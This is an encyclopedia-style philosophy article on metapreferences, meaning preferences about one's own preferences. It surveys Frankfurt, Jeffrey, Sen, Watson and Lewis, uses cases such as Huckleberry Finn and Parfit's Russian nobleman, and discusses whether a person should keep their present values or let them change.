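# Metapreferences: preferences about one's own future preferences

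## What a metapreference is

A metapreference is a preference about what one's own preferences are now, what they will become, or how they may change. The usual example is a smoker who prefers smoking to not smoking, and so smokes, but would rather be someone who preferred not to smoke. This second preference is a metapreference because it is about his own preference for smoking.

Philosophers and economists gave the idea its present form in the 1970s. Harry Frankfurt used it in a theory of free will, Richard Jeffrey in the logic of decision, and Amartya Sen in a criticism of economics. Each used his own terms, and many later writers say "second-order preference". Metapreferences are also common in everyday life. People wish they liked vegetables more or envied their friends less, and some want to be the sort of person who can be persuaded by a good argument. Wishes like the last one are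 relevant to ethics because they are about a person's values, which are the preferences, including moral ones, that the person treats as reasons for judging and acting.

### Preferences, and rankings of preferences

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) draw on psychology to distinguish a desire, which has a single object, from a preference, which compares alternatives. They suggest treating a preference as a comparison between desires. A smoker may desire both a cigarette and a clear chest, and his preference is how he ranks them. Their own definition is looser and includes any mental process, reflective or automatic, that causes liking or disliking. A first-order preference is a ranking of things other than one's own preferences, such as smoking over not smoking.

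Some notation helps from here on. Following the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A ≻ B means that someone strictly prefers A to B, and A ∼ B that he is indifferent between them. Let S be smoking and N not smoking. The pair has two strict rankings:

- R₁: S ≻ N
- R₂: N ≻ S

The smoker has preference ranking R₁ but would prefer to have R₂. This metapreference is written R₂ ≻ₘ R₁, where the subscript m indicates a comparison between rankings rather than acts.

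The smoker does not contradict himself by holding both S ≻ N and R₂ ≻ₘ R₁, because the first compares options and the second compares preferences. He would contradict himself if he held both S ≻ N and N ≻ S, since strictly preferring one thing to another rules out the reverse preference. His actual preferences would conflict only if anyone who ranks R₂ above R₁ must also rank N above S. The logic of preference does not imply this, and everyday examples count against it. A man can wish that he enjoyed opera and still prefer to stay at home this evening.

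Preferences can be consistent without being rational, though. One criticism in decision theory holds that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If so, the smoker's state of mind is possible but irrational, and a philosopher who wants to describe him sympathetically needs something other than a ranking of preference rankings.

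### Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen

Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" is about desires, not rankings. As *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) summarises it, a first-order desire has the form "A wants to X", where X is an action, and a second-order desire has the form "A wants to want to X". Frankfurt uses "will" only for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition, because he does not want the craving to move him to act.

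Smokers can differ in the same way: one wants the craving gone, while another doesn't mind feeling it as long as he doesn't act on it. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan interprets the wish to give up smoking as a desire not to be effectively motivated by the desire to smoke. That may or may not amount to a desire to be without the desire, and Greenspan calls conflating the two a common misreading of Frankfurt. The notation above fits the second smoker better, because a person with R₂ may still desire a cigarette but ranks abstaining higher. If a preference is whichever desire prevails over competing desires, then R₂ ≻ₘ R₁ comes close to a second-order volition.

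Frankfurt thought these volitions were what made someone a person. *Frankfurt's Theory* sets this out as a pair of definitions: a person necessarily has second-order volitions, and a "wanton" has none. In Frankfurt's words, the wanton "does not care about his will". He counted all non-human animals, young children and some adults as wantons, and he allowed that a wanton may reason perfectly well about how to get what he wants. Three drug addicts illustrate the point. With S now standing for taking the drug, their attitudes look like this:

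| Addict | First-order preference | Metapreference |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | S ≻ N | R₂ ≻ₘ R₁ |
| Willing | S ≻ N | R₁ ≻ₘ R₂ |
| Wanton | S ≻ N | none |

All three take the drug. Only the unwilling addict can meaningfully complain that a force other than his own moves him to it.

"None" in the last row is different from R₁ ∼ₘ R₂. An indifferent addict has compared the two rankings and prefers neither, whereas the wanton has not compared them. Economists often assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any A and B a person either prefers one or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyday preferences are often incomplete and don't need to be complete. Someone who knows which of five things she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Metapreferences are probably even less complete, since most people have never asked themselves whether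 they would rather prefer tea or coffee.

Jeffrey's paper "Preference among Preferences" appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). In his decision theory the things a person ranks are propositions, and the connective "pref" stands between two sentences to make a third. "N pref S" is therefore itself a sentence, and it can stand on either side of another "pref". The smoker's metapreference comes out as

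(N pref S) pref (S pref N).

Jeffrey thus needs no new kind of attitude for metapreferences, because the ordinary relation of preference applies to facts about one's preferences just as it applies to cigarettes. It can also apply to metapreferences themselves, and again at each higher level, which critics object leads to an infinite regress. Franklin and colleagues suggest that the desire for consistency in one's ethics may be a third-order preference, since it concerns how conflicts among lower-order preferences should be resolved.

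Philosophers connect Jeffrey's smoker with *akrasia*, or weakness of will, but his weakness is unusual. In the notation, he does what he prefers, and the conflict is between that preference and the one he would rather have.

Economists of the time used a single ordering to represent a person's welfare, his choices and his opinion of what ought to be done. In *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), and again in *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen thought that one ordering could not represent all three. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts how he separated sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is torturing others makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture improves your own welfare. If knowing about it leaves you no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. Commitment breaks the link between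 choice and welfare because it makes people choose things that do not serve them best.

John Harsanyi had already proposed giving each person two orderings, one ethical and one subjective. Sen objected that this gives no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He proposed a ranking of rankings, or metaranking. If X is a set of options and Y is the set of all rankings of X, a metaranking is an ordering of Y.

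A metaranking adds little to the smoker's case, where there are only two options, but it adds a good deal when there are three, because three options have six strict rankings. Suppose a man prefers lamb to fish and fish to lentils, but thinks he morally ought to have the reverse ranking and doubts he ever will. He can still judge that preferring fish to lentils and lentils to lamb would be an improvement. A moral code that identified only the best ranking would not help him compare the other five, whereas a metaranking gives him some guidance.

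Sen's version also covers people who act on the higher ranking before the lower one has changed. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" and orders the vegetarian dish while still liking the lamb better. The economic model in *Preference over preferences* uses this idea to define preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. Such an agent values willingly giving up one thing for another. By that definition, the reluctant vegetarian has everything he wanted. But if a smoker wanted to stop longing for cigarettes, abstaining while he still longs for them doesn't give him what he wanted, so the definition covers only some of the cases that ordinary speech would include.

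A metapreference can also rank the separate comparisons inside one ranking, rather than whole rankings. Haret and Wallner (2021) model this in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, where an agent starts with an existing order and has to accept a new preference. Suppose the man at dinner begins with lamb ≻ fish ≻ lentils and now accepts that lentils come before lamb. If he simply adds the new comparison, his preferences form a cycle: lamb over fish, fish over lentils, lentils over lamb. He has to drop a comparison, and which one he drops depends on which he cares about more.

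- If he would sooner keep lamb ≻ fish, he ends with lentils ≻ lamb ≻ fish.
- If he would sooner keep fish ≻ lentils, he ends with fish ≻ lentils ≻ lamb.
- If he is indifferent between the two, he gives up both and keeps only lentils ≻ lamb, with fish unplaced.

Haret and Wallner do not say which of these he ought to choose. They supply conditions under which his choices hang together.

### Now, later, and the way from one to the other

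The smoker's wish is about his present preferences. A metapreference can also be about future ones, and a person may want her future preferences to differ from those she wants now. For example, a student may be content to prefer late nights to early mornings but hope that she no longer does at forty. She sees nothing wrong with the preference now but thinks it would be wrong for the person she expects to be.

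Or the object can be the process that leads from one set of preferences to the next. Franklin and colleagues call a preference of this kind a preference-change preference. They introduce it alongside metapreferences, but it is simplest to count it as one kind of metapreference, since it too is about one's own preferences. The way to detect it is to hold the beginning and the end fixed and vary the route. Let p be a year of thinking about his health and his habits, and q a hypnotist who visits the smoker in his sleep. Both take him from R₁ to R₂. If he cares which it is, he has a preference of the form

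(p, R₂) ≻ₘ (q, R₂),

and no ranking of R₁ and R₂ by themselves could express it. Franklin and colleagues report one argument for caring: a person who acquires a preference by subliminal means cannot correctly understand why she has it, as she was unaware of what caused it. On this argument learning and deliberate work on one's character are acceptable. Manipulation, which changes someone's preferences by a route that bypasses or subverts their capacity to reason about the change, is not.

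The three objects are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In a short talk, *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Charlie Steiner said that an action which changes a person's preferences will probably change her metapreferences too. Someone who sets out to develop more empathy may afterwards want further changes that she would not have wanted before. In the discussion that followed, Ben Pace said that trying to become more or less agreeable can have surprising effects on one's values. Both men were speaking informally and offered no data, but the difficulty they describe is real for anyone who tries to choose a later preference in isolation.

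Two metapreferences that matter a great deal in ethics belong to different categories. Openness to counterarguments, the wish to be someone who is moved by good counterarguments, is a preference-change preference. It favours one way of changing over others without specifying which preferences should result. A meat-eater who reads the case for vegetarianism hoping it will convert him has a different attitude, because he wants to end up with a particular preference. Unlike the open-minded reader, he will be disappointed if the arguments turn out to be poor.

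Valuing uncertainty is mainly about the present. A person who wants to hold her values provisionally need not want different values; she wants to be less certain of the ones she has. Expressing this requires a notation that includes degrees of confidence, since she might prefer being 70 per cent confident in one ranking and 30 per cent in its rival to being certain of either. Such a person will often welcome argument as well, but someone can hold all their values loosely and never listen to anyone, or be sure of them and still want to hear the strongest objections.

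### What a metapreference is not

Suppose a millionaire offers the smoker a large sum if he comes to prefer not smoking. He would now like to have R₂, and on paper his attitude is the same R₂ ≻ₘ R₁ as before. But he is ranking R₂ with the money against R₁ without it, and he would lose this attitude if the offer were withdrawn. A true metapreference can also have a further reason behind it, since most people who want to stop wanting cigarettes have a good reason, which is that smoking causes disease. A better test is how the reason relates to the preference. Disease is a reason against preferring to smoke because that preference leads people to smoke. The money has no such connection to the preference, since the millionaire could have offered the same sum for preferring a particular wallpaper.

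A bare ordering cannot show this difference. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises orderings in general on this ground, because they record that a person puts one thing above another but cannot record why. It considers metapreferences among the possible repairs, and concludes that repairs of this sort work only by borrowing judgements about what matters from outside the theory of preference. The examples of the smoker and the millionaire support the point about outside judgements, since telling the two attitudes apart required a judgement about which reasons are relevant. The notation is still useful for describing the structure of the attitude.

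Self-control is related to having a metapreference but distinct from it. A smoker who throws away his cigarettes and leaves his wallet at home has a plan that removes S from his options or makes it harder to choose. His ranking of S and N can stay exactly as it was. A contented smoker with a medical examination on Friday may do all this without wanting to be different. Another smoker may long to be different and never make a plan. Plans are often a sign of a metapreference, particularly the kind Greenspan describes, in which the smoker wants his craving to be overridden.

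A metapreference also differs from the belief that smoking is bad, or that it would be better not to want to smoke. Franklin and colleagues distinguish cognitive states, which represent how the world is, from conative states, which aim to bring something about. The belief is cognitive, whereas a metapreference is conative. Some people who believe they ought to care more about distant strangers don't want to care more, and are relieved that they don't. People can easily confuse the two in themselves, because someone who thinks a decent person would want to change may sincerely report wanting to.

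Philosophers dispute how far such beliefs can be true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes, and anti-realists deny this. A realist can say that a person who wishes he cared less about strangers is mistaken, much as he might be about a date or a distance. An anti-realist can criticise the wish only by appealing to somebody's attitudes, whether the person's own or the critic's.

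### How to tell that someone has one

Steiner lists three things people may mean when they say that a smoker "wants to quit". They may mean that he would take a pill that stopped him from smoking if someone offered it, that he has certain feelings and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit, or that he would want his wish to smoke discounted. In Steiner's example of the third, the smoker would try to alter the code of a powerful AI so that it did not treat smoking as one of his real preferences. Steiner thinks these form a pattern with no common essence, and that "metapreference" is a name for the pattern.

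Each of the three can mislead on its own. A man might take the pill only to please his wife. He might also refuse it and still have the metapreference, because he wants to stop by his own efforts rather than with a drug. In that case a preference-change preference hides a metapreference about the result, and an observer who relied only on the pill test would conclude that he is happy as he is. What he says can mislead in the other direction, since he may claim a metapreference he doesn't have. Franklin and colleagues note that, in general, people do not always report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. Wanting the wish discounted seems to be the best evidence of the three that he disowns it, but it is also the hardest to observe.

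A person's ordinary behavior is weaker evidence of his metapreferences than any of these. A man who lights a cigarette may prefer smoking and be acting rationally, or he may prefer not smoking and be acting irrationally, and his behavior is the same in both cases. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that, without normative assumptions, nobody can learn from observation both what an agent prefers and how rational he is. The agent's metapreference is a third unknown. Sen had reached a similar conclusion about commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes him as saying that the evidence must involve other sources, "including introspection and discussion".

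One way to use discussion without trusting it blindly is to ask people about a particular choice. In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira describes Norah, who takes a Snickers bar over an apple. An observer might assume that she made a mistake. Ferreira proposes relying on "confirmed choices", and uses what people say about their own choices, their stated meta-choices, to separate preferences that match their own judgement of what is good for them from those that do not. Norah stands by the Snickers, so the observer was wrong. The smoker presumably would not stand by his cigarette if asked the same question.

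Haret and Wallner show that the inference in their model also works in reverse. An observer can work out which comparisons mattered more to someone from the ones he keeps and drops when he has to revise a ranking. If the man at dinner accepts that lentils come before lamb and ends with fish on top, he has kept his preference for fish over lentils and given up his preference for lamb over fish. This shows that the first mattered more to him, even if he never said so.

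## Whether a metapreference overrules the preference it judges

A smoker who would rather not want cigarettes has to decide what to do when a friend offers him one. His first-order preference favours taking it. It is natural to side with his metapreference instead, because it seems to represent what he really thinks about smoking. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. A metapreference expresses what a person stands for.
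2. What a person stands for should govern what she does.
3. So when a metapreference conflicts with the preference it judges, the metapreference should win.

The conclusion depends on the further assumption that the first-order preference does not also express what the person stands for. If a woman loves her difficult brother but sometimes wishes she didn't, her love may express what she stands for at least as much as her wish does.

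The second premise can also mean two things. It may be a claim about autonomy, that a person's life is more her own when she lives by what she stands for. Or it may be a claim about acting rightly, which is much more doubtful because people can stand for terrible things. A committed persecutor who overcomes a moment of pity acts autonomously, but he would have done better to give in to the pity.

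### The regress

The first premise seems true in the smoker's case partly because he has only one metapreference and a good reason for it. In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson questioned whether metapreferences have any special standing in general. Frankfurt's wanton does not care which of his desires moves him. Watson replied that a person could also be a wanton about his second-order volitions and not care which of them prevailed. He wrote that these volitions are "themselves simply desires", so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires.

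Suppose the smoker wants to lose his taste for cigarettes for the sake of his lungs, but also wants to keep it because it reminds him of his grandfather. These metapreferences conflict, and both are second-order, so their order can't settle which one reflects what he really wants. He could form a third-order preference about which should prevail, but his third-order preferences might conflict too.

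Suppose a preference of order n has authority only if a preference of order n + 1 endorses it. Either the series of endorsements never ends, which no one can manage, or it ends at some order k. If it ends, the preference at k has no authority to pass down to the preferences below it. A defender of this view can answer that the preference at k gets its authority from some other source, but a first-order preference might draw on that source too. In that case, being of a higher order no longer explains why one preference should overrule another.

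Frankfurt addressed this difficulty in the same 1971 article. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with one of his first-order desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question about it. Watson found this arbitrary, since it seemed to mean only that the person refuses to go on to higher orders. He added that if commitment settles the matter, a person can commit himself directly to a course of action, such as not smoking, without forming any desire about his desires.

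Frankfurt tried again in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), where he compared the person to someone checking a sum. She can stop checking without being arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that further accurate inquiry would not change her mind. This reply is better because it explains how stopping can be reasonable. But confidence about a sum is worth having because the sum has a correct answer, whether or not anyone is confident of it. The dispute is about whether desires have anything similar. If they do, a desire gets its authority from the correct answer and not from being higher-order.

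"The Faintest Passion" (1992) explains wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no tendency to change her state of mind. This stops the regress, since an absence of restlessness doesn't need a further desire to endorse it. What she gains by it is less clear. She may be free of restlessness because she has thought matters through, but she may also be depressed, too tired to care, or unaware that she could live differently. She can be just as free of restlessness about a first-order preference on which she has no higher-order view. A wholehearted person is not divided, which may be enough for autonomy on some accounts, but this gives no general reason why the higher preference should prevail when a person is divided.

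### Watson's alternative

Watson thought that Frankfurt had divided the mind in the wrong place, and that what matters is whether a desire comes from the person's judgement about what is worth doing. His example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player has this desire even though he sees no value at all in the injury.

A person's values, on this account, are the principles and ends that he would describe in a calm and honest moment as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. They are mostly about courses of action. People usually ask which course is most worth pursuing before they ask which of their desires they want to act on, and the reasons that answer the first question also answer the second. If the smoker judges that cigarettes aren't worth the damage, that judgement is his reason both for abstaining and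 for wanting his craving to be ineffective. His metapreference should override the craving because it rests on that judgement, and it would have no special authority without it.

A person can also question his values, which might seem to restart the regress. Watson answers that he can reject some of his values only from the standpoint of his other values, and that he cannot step outside all of them at once without ceasing to have any standpoint, so no higher judge is necessary. This is a good answer if the issue is whose standpoint it is, but it leaves open whether the standpoint is a good one.

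It is also hard to say when a person occupies the standpoint from which their preferences should be judged. Watson warns that a strong desire can colour someone's judgement for as long as it lasts, so he relies on cool moments. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. For example, a man who decides at his desk that he should care less about his friends, but forgets this whenever he is with them, might reasonably distrust the judgement he made at his desk.

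### Lewis on desiring to desire

The philosopher David Lewis gave metapreferences a larger role, by using them to define value itself. He did so in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). In the reprint of his own paper, Lewis (1999) begins with a schema: a thing of the right kind counts as a value just in case ideal conditions would dispose us to value it. The paper then fills in the terms. Valuing a thing is desiring to desire it. The ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as vividly and thoroughly as possible what it would be like for the thing to come about. Putting these together:

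X is a value if and only if, under full imaginative acquaintance with X, we would be disposed to desire to desire X.

Lewis defines valuing by second-order desires because an addict can desire his drug without valuing it, if he desires not to desire it. By this definition, a third-order desire is a desire to value something, which is different from valuing it. The definition doesn't explain why second-order desires should matter more than others, which was Watson's question. The requirement of imaginative acquaintance partly answers it, by excluding wishes that last only while a person has a vague or romantic picture of their object. For example, a person has not discovered a value if he wishes he wanted a life of solitude but stops wishing it once he vividly imagines the winters.

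Lewis's definition makes some moral disagreements resolvable. Suppose two people with the same underlying dispositions disagree about whether loyalty to a bad friend is a value. Then at least one of them is wrong about what both would desire to desire, and she might discover this by imagining such a friendship more fully. Lewis stresses that his theory is subjective only in that it analyses value in terms of attitudes, and that it does not make everyone's opinions about value automatically true.

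The case is different if their dispositions would still differ after they had both imagined everything there was to imagine. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories of this type. If "we" includes both people, the loyalty is a value only if both are disposed to value it, and very little may turn out to be a value. If "we" covers only the speaker and people like her, both can speak truly when one calls the loyalty a value and the other denies it, and it is no longer obvious what they disagree about. In *What Would Lewis Do?*, Nolan (2021) quotes Lewis's label for his position, "subjectivism with bells and whistles", and explains it as the view that what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes. A moral realist would say that one of the two is mistaken about the loyalty itself, whatever either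 is disposed to desire.

Lewis himself raised a serious objection. If our dispositions had been different, it seems that different things would have been values. It is hard to accept that cruelty would be good if a people wanted to be people who enjoyed it, even after vividly imagining the victims' pain. Lewis says that his theory doesn't quite imply this, but that it "comes too close for comfort". A defender can reply that the word "value" refers to the dispositions we actually have, so we can truly say that those people's cruelty would be no value. But they could define the word by their own dispositions and truly say, in their language, that it was. The theory gives no reason to think that our dispositions are better than theirs, except that they are ours.

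The definition is meant to link value with motivation, but it is unclear how strong the link is. Michael Smith, in his paper for the symposium, describes why dispositional theories are attractive. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs and also to motivate, yet on a common view motivation requires a desire, and a belief is not a desire. A dispositional theory would reconcile these claims, if it worked, by treating moral judgements as beliefs about what we would favour. Smith had reservations about the kind of link that Lewis's version provides. Part of the difficulty may be that a person can judge something to be a value and still be far from acting on it. She believes that she would desire to desire it under ideal conditions, but she may not desire to desire it now. Even if she does, she may not desire the thing itself, as when the smoker reaches for his cigarettes.

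### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contains a well-known case in which the lower preference seems better than the higher one. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery, and as their raft nears the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He has grown up believing that slaves are property, so he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two slave hunters ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black, he tries to tell the truth, finds he can't, and says the man is white.

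Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, interprets Huck's dilemma over giving Jim up as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. He notes that Huck has reasons for giving Jim up but only a feeling in favor of protecting him. Bennett doesn't discuss second-order desires, but Huck seems to have one. Huck says that he "warn't man enough" to tell the hunters, and regrets that he never learned to do right. He would apparently rather be someone whom Jim's words could not have stopped.

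In Huck's case, the argument for authority favours that wish. Yet most readers are glad that his sympathy prevailed over it, and they don't think he did the right thing merely by luck. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (1999) call his case inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing against one's own judgement of what is right. They think Huck's act shows that he is a good-hearted boy. If so, his sympathy is part of what he stands for, and the argument's unstated assumption is false.

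Others deny that the sympathy can have this standing. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) describes and argues against James Montmarquet's view that Huck deserves no praise because he doesn't believe he ought to help Jim. In a related objection to Arpaly and Schroeder, Zoë Johnson King argues that a person who has no idea she is performing an act of a certain type performs it by accident, and so deserves no moral credit for it. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, answers her with the example of cyclists, who begin a turn by briefly steering the opposite way. Most of them have no idea that they do this, yet they learned to do it and do so reliably. So a person can respond to something without knowing that she does. But Holton doubts that Huck is like the cyclists, because Huck notices what he is doing and knows that he and Jim trust each other.

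Holton's interpretation weakens Huck as a counterexample. When Twain read the chapter aloud on a tour that began in 1895, he added a line in which Huck can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". On that evidence, Huck had no settled judgement to act against. His impulse to help Jim already seemed moral to him, and it conflicted with his conscience. If so, his wish to be harder never expressed what he stood for as a whole, and the problem is in the first premise. Arpaly replies that her argument doesn't depend on understanding Twain correctly. She can use another example, such as a young admirer of Ayn Rand who believes that selfishness is right but isn't selfish. If he also wishes he cared less about other people, his friends have good reason to hope he doesn't get his wish.

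Huck reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he decides to stop trying to do right and instead do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks this was a mistake, although a fortunate one in a boy so kind, because principles protect people from acting badly when they are angry or depressed and their sympathies fail them. Huck couldn't see that he might keep his principles but change their content, using his sympathies to check them. Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen, whom the First World War turned from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. On this view, a first-order feeling can be evidence against a metapreference, so Huck's reluctance to betray Jim was a reason for him to ask whether he should want to be rid of it.

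But Bennett does not give sympathy a "blank cheque". A mother whose sick child clings to her and screams is right to hand him to the doctor, and would be right to wish that his screams moved her less. In Bennett's view, Heinrich Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it on principle. Holton disagrees. In the speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler restricted decency to "those of our own blood", and Holton finds no evidence that he ever felt sympathy for the people he murdered. If Holton is right, Himmler had no first-order sympathy that could have corrected his principles.

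### Weighing the two

The mother and Huck need opposite verdicts, so a rule that always puts one level above the other will be wrong about one of them. The alternative is to weigh the two preferences against each other. Franklin and colleagues think that any ethics of preference change must include metapreferences, but they add in a footnote that a weak metapreference should not automatically override a strongly held first-order preference. Someone with a passing wish to be more ambitious and a deep, lasting love of her quiet life should probably keep that life.

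A weighing view should give most of the weight to what the person values, rather than to how strongly each preference is felt. Franklin and colleagues mention people who have racist or sexist instincts and want not to have them. Such an instinct shouldn't win just because it is stronger than a calm wish to lose it that the person rarely thinks about. Watson had noticed that "what one most wants" can mean either the object of one's strongest desire or what one values most. Strength may still matter, because frustrating a strong desire can make a person miserable.

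When weighing a metapreference against the preference it judges, it also matters whether the person still finds that preference worthwhile or disowns it altogether. One of Watson's two celibates has decided that abstinence is the most fulfilling life for him, but he still sees some value in sex and regards giving it up as a loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no value in them. The first man has reasons on both sides. For the second, the desire counts only as a source of discomfort, which he could remove by satisfying the desire or, as Watson suggests, by taking cold showers. But Huck's case shows that a person can be wrong to disown a preference, so even this kind of metapreference can't be decisive.

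Weighing doesn't entirely escape the regress either. We still need a basis for deciding how much a metapreference counts, even if we assign numerical weights, as Stuart Armstrong proposes. If the basis is how much the person wants his metapreferences to count, that is a third-order preference, and we can ask about its weight too. If the basis is how good his reasons are, the regress stops, but the weighing then depends on a judgement of those reasons that he may not share.

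What looks like a metapreference may only be a belief about what it is respectable to want, so it helps to check before weighing it against the preference it judges. Watson describes a man who has learned to think that divorce is always to be avoided, and who still recoils from it although he sees no justification for staying married. He may call divorce wicked and feel guilty at the thought of it. If he also says he wishes he wanted to stay, he may only be reporting what he thinks a decent husband would want. That belief could still be true, which would give him a reason to try to change. But it would be wrong to count it as his own wish and let it override his wish to leave on that basis. One useful question is whether he would still want to change if nobody else would ever know.

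Huck passes that test. Bennett says that Huck scarcely cares what respectable people think, and rejects as "hopelessly wrong" a critic's view that he wavers between honesty and respectability. Huck sincerely believes that he owes it to Miss Watson to give Jim up, so removing his merely respectable wishes would leave the worst part of his conscience in place. Twain thought that early training could make a conscience approve of almost anything. Holton adds that conscience in the novel applies whichever code is at hand, even codes that contradict each other, so Huck would have felt guilty whatever he did. His guilt is therefore poor evidence of which kind of person he would rather be.

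## Keeping one's present values or letting them change

A person who expects her values to change can sometimes prevent it, and there is a simple argument that she should:

1. I should judge outcomes by the values I have now.
2. If my values change, my later self will act on the new ones, and the results will be worse by the values I have now.
3. So, unless the change brings some compensating benefit, I should prevent it.

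The usual illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi predicts that he will kill if he takes it, which is terrible by his present values. He knows the killings would seem fine to him afterwards, but this doesn't reassure him. As erratio, a writer on the forum LessWrong, explains, Gandhi doesn't want his future self to do things that his current self isn't comfortable with.

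A utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much a person values it, makes the argument more exact. Let U₀ be Gandhi's utility function now and U₁ the one he would have after taking the pill. Later he will have to choose from some set of options. If his values stay the same, he will choose the option with the highest U₀, which we can call a₀. If they change, he will choose the option with the highest U₁, which we can call a₁. No available option has a higher U₀ than a₀, so

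U₀(a₀) ≥ U₀(a₁).

Changing his values therefore cannot improve his later choices, as judged by his present values. At best it makes no difference, for example when both utility functions rank the same option first.

The inequality compares only his later choices, so a large enough benefit from some other source could still justify the change. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* discusses a Gandhi who is offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent more murderous. He would probably behave much as before, and he could do a great deal of good with the money. But suppose he can keep taking pills, and every version of him is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous than he already is. The original Gandhi goes down to 95 per cent of his old pacifism, the 95 per cent Gandhi goes down to 90, and eventually he is killing everyone in sight. Someone who applies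 the argument one step at a time protects the values he has at each step, but may lose the values he started with. Gandhi might do better to decide in advance where he will stop, and hold himself to that limit.

### The nobleman's promise

Values usually change more slowly than this, and without a pill. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks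 her to revoke the document.

Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. There are exceptions when his judgement is impaired, as when a man begs for the cigarettes he asked you to keep from him, or when Odysseus hears the Sirens. The nobleman's judgement isn't impaired, so if his wife still thinks he can't release her, she must believe that the man she made the promise to is, in some sense, not the man who is asking.

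Parfit thinks this belief makes sense. On the view of personal identity he explores, a person's survival consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. We can then describe one life as a series of selves, as historians divide one country's past into successive nations. On this description, the young man to whom the wife made her promise no longer exists, so he can't release her from it.

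This explains her loyalty, but it raises a problem for her husband's plan. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has given away someone else's inheritance. Parfit notes that it is plausible to say a person can bind only his present self. The plan may still be right because the peasants have a claim to the land, but then their claim justifies it, regardless of whose values came first. A young reactionary might also fear that he will grow generous with age, and make his wife promise to keep the land from the peasants. The argument for preserving one's values supports him equally well, since it doesn't depend on whether the values are good.

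People may also want to keep their values for reasons that don't depend on what their later selves would do. Parfit quotes a passage from Proust about the dread of losing one's friends, which grows worse at the thought that one may not even grieve for them. Someone can feel this dread even if her friends would manage well without her.

### When present values favour change

Sometimes a person's present values give weight to what she will want later. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend asks him on Monday what to deliver on Friday, he should ask for chocolate, because what he values all week is the pleasure of eating. Pettigrew once told his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother replied that he didn't want to, because then he would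 end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke uses the preservation argument, which is absurd here because his only objection to broccoli is the taste.

*Self-modification, morality, and drugs* compares Gandhi with a person with a pollen allergy. She has to care about pollen because it makes her miserable, but she would gladly take a drug that stopped her caring. Gandhi's concern about murder is different because he wants other people to live, and doesn't just want to avoid his own distress at their deaths.

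Many values matter more than a dislike of broccoli but less than an objection to murder. A woman who now despises comfort may still save for a comfortable old age because she expects to want one. Subjectivism holds that people's reasons depend on their desires. Parfit objected that it can't explain why a reason she will have later should already count in her decisions. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was only partly right but accepts that future reasons sometimes should count in present decisions. If so, not caring about something now isn't always a good reason to ignore the fact that one will care about it later.

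The preservation argument is also weaker for someone who suspects that her present values are mistaken. We judge evidence by our present beliefs, but this doesn't give us a reason to avoid learning things that would change them. Pettigrew considers a theory on which values work the same way. It treats a person's utilities as her best estimates of how valuable things really are, so when her values change, her opinion about what is valuable has changed. The theory suits a moral realist, but Pettigrew finds it implausibly strong.

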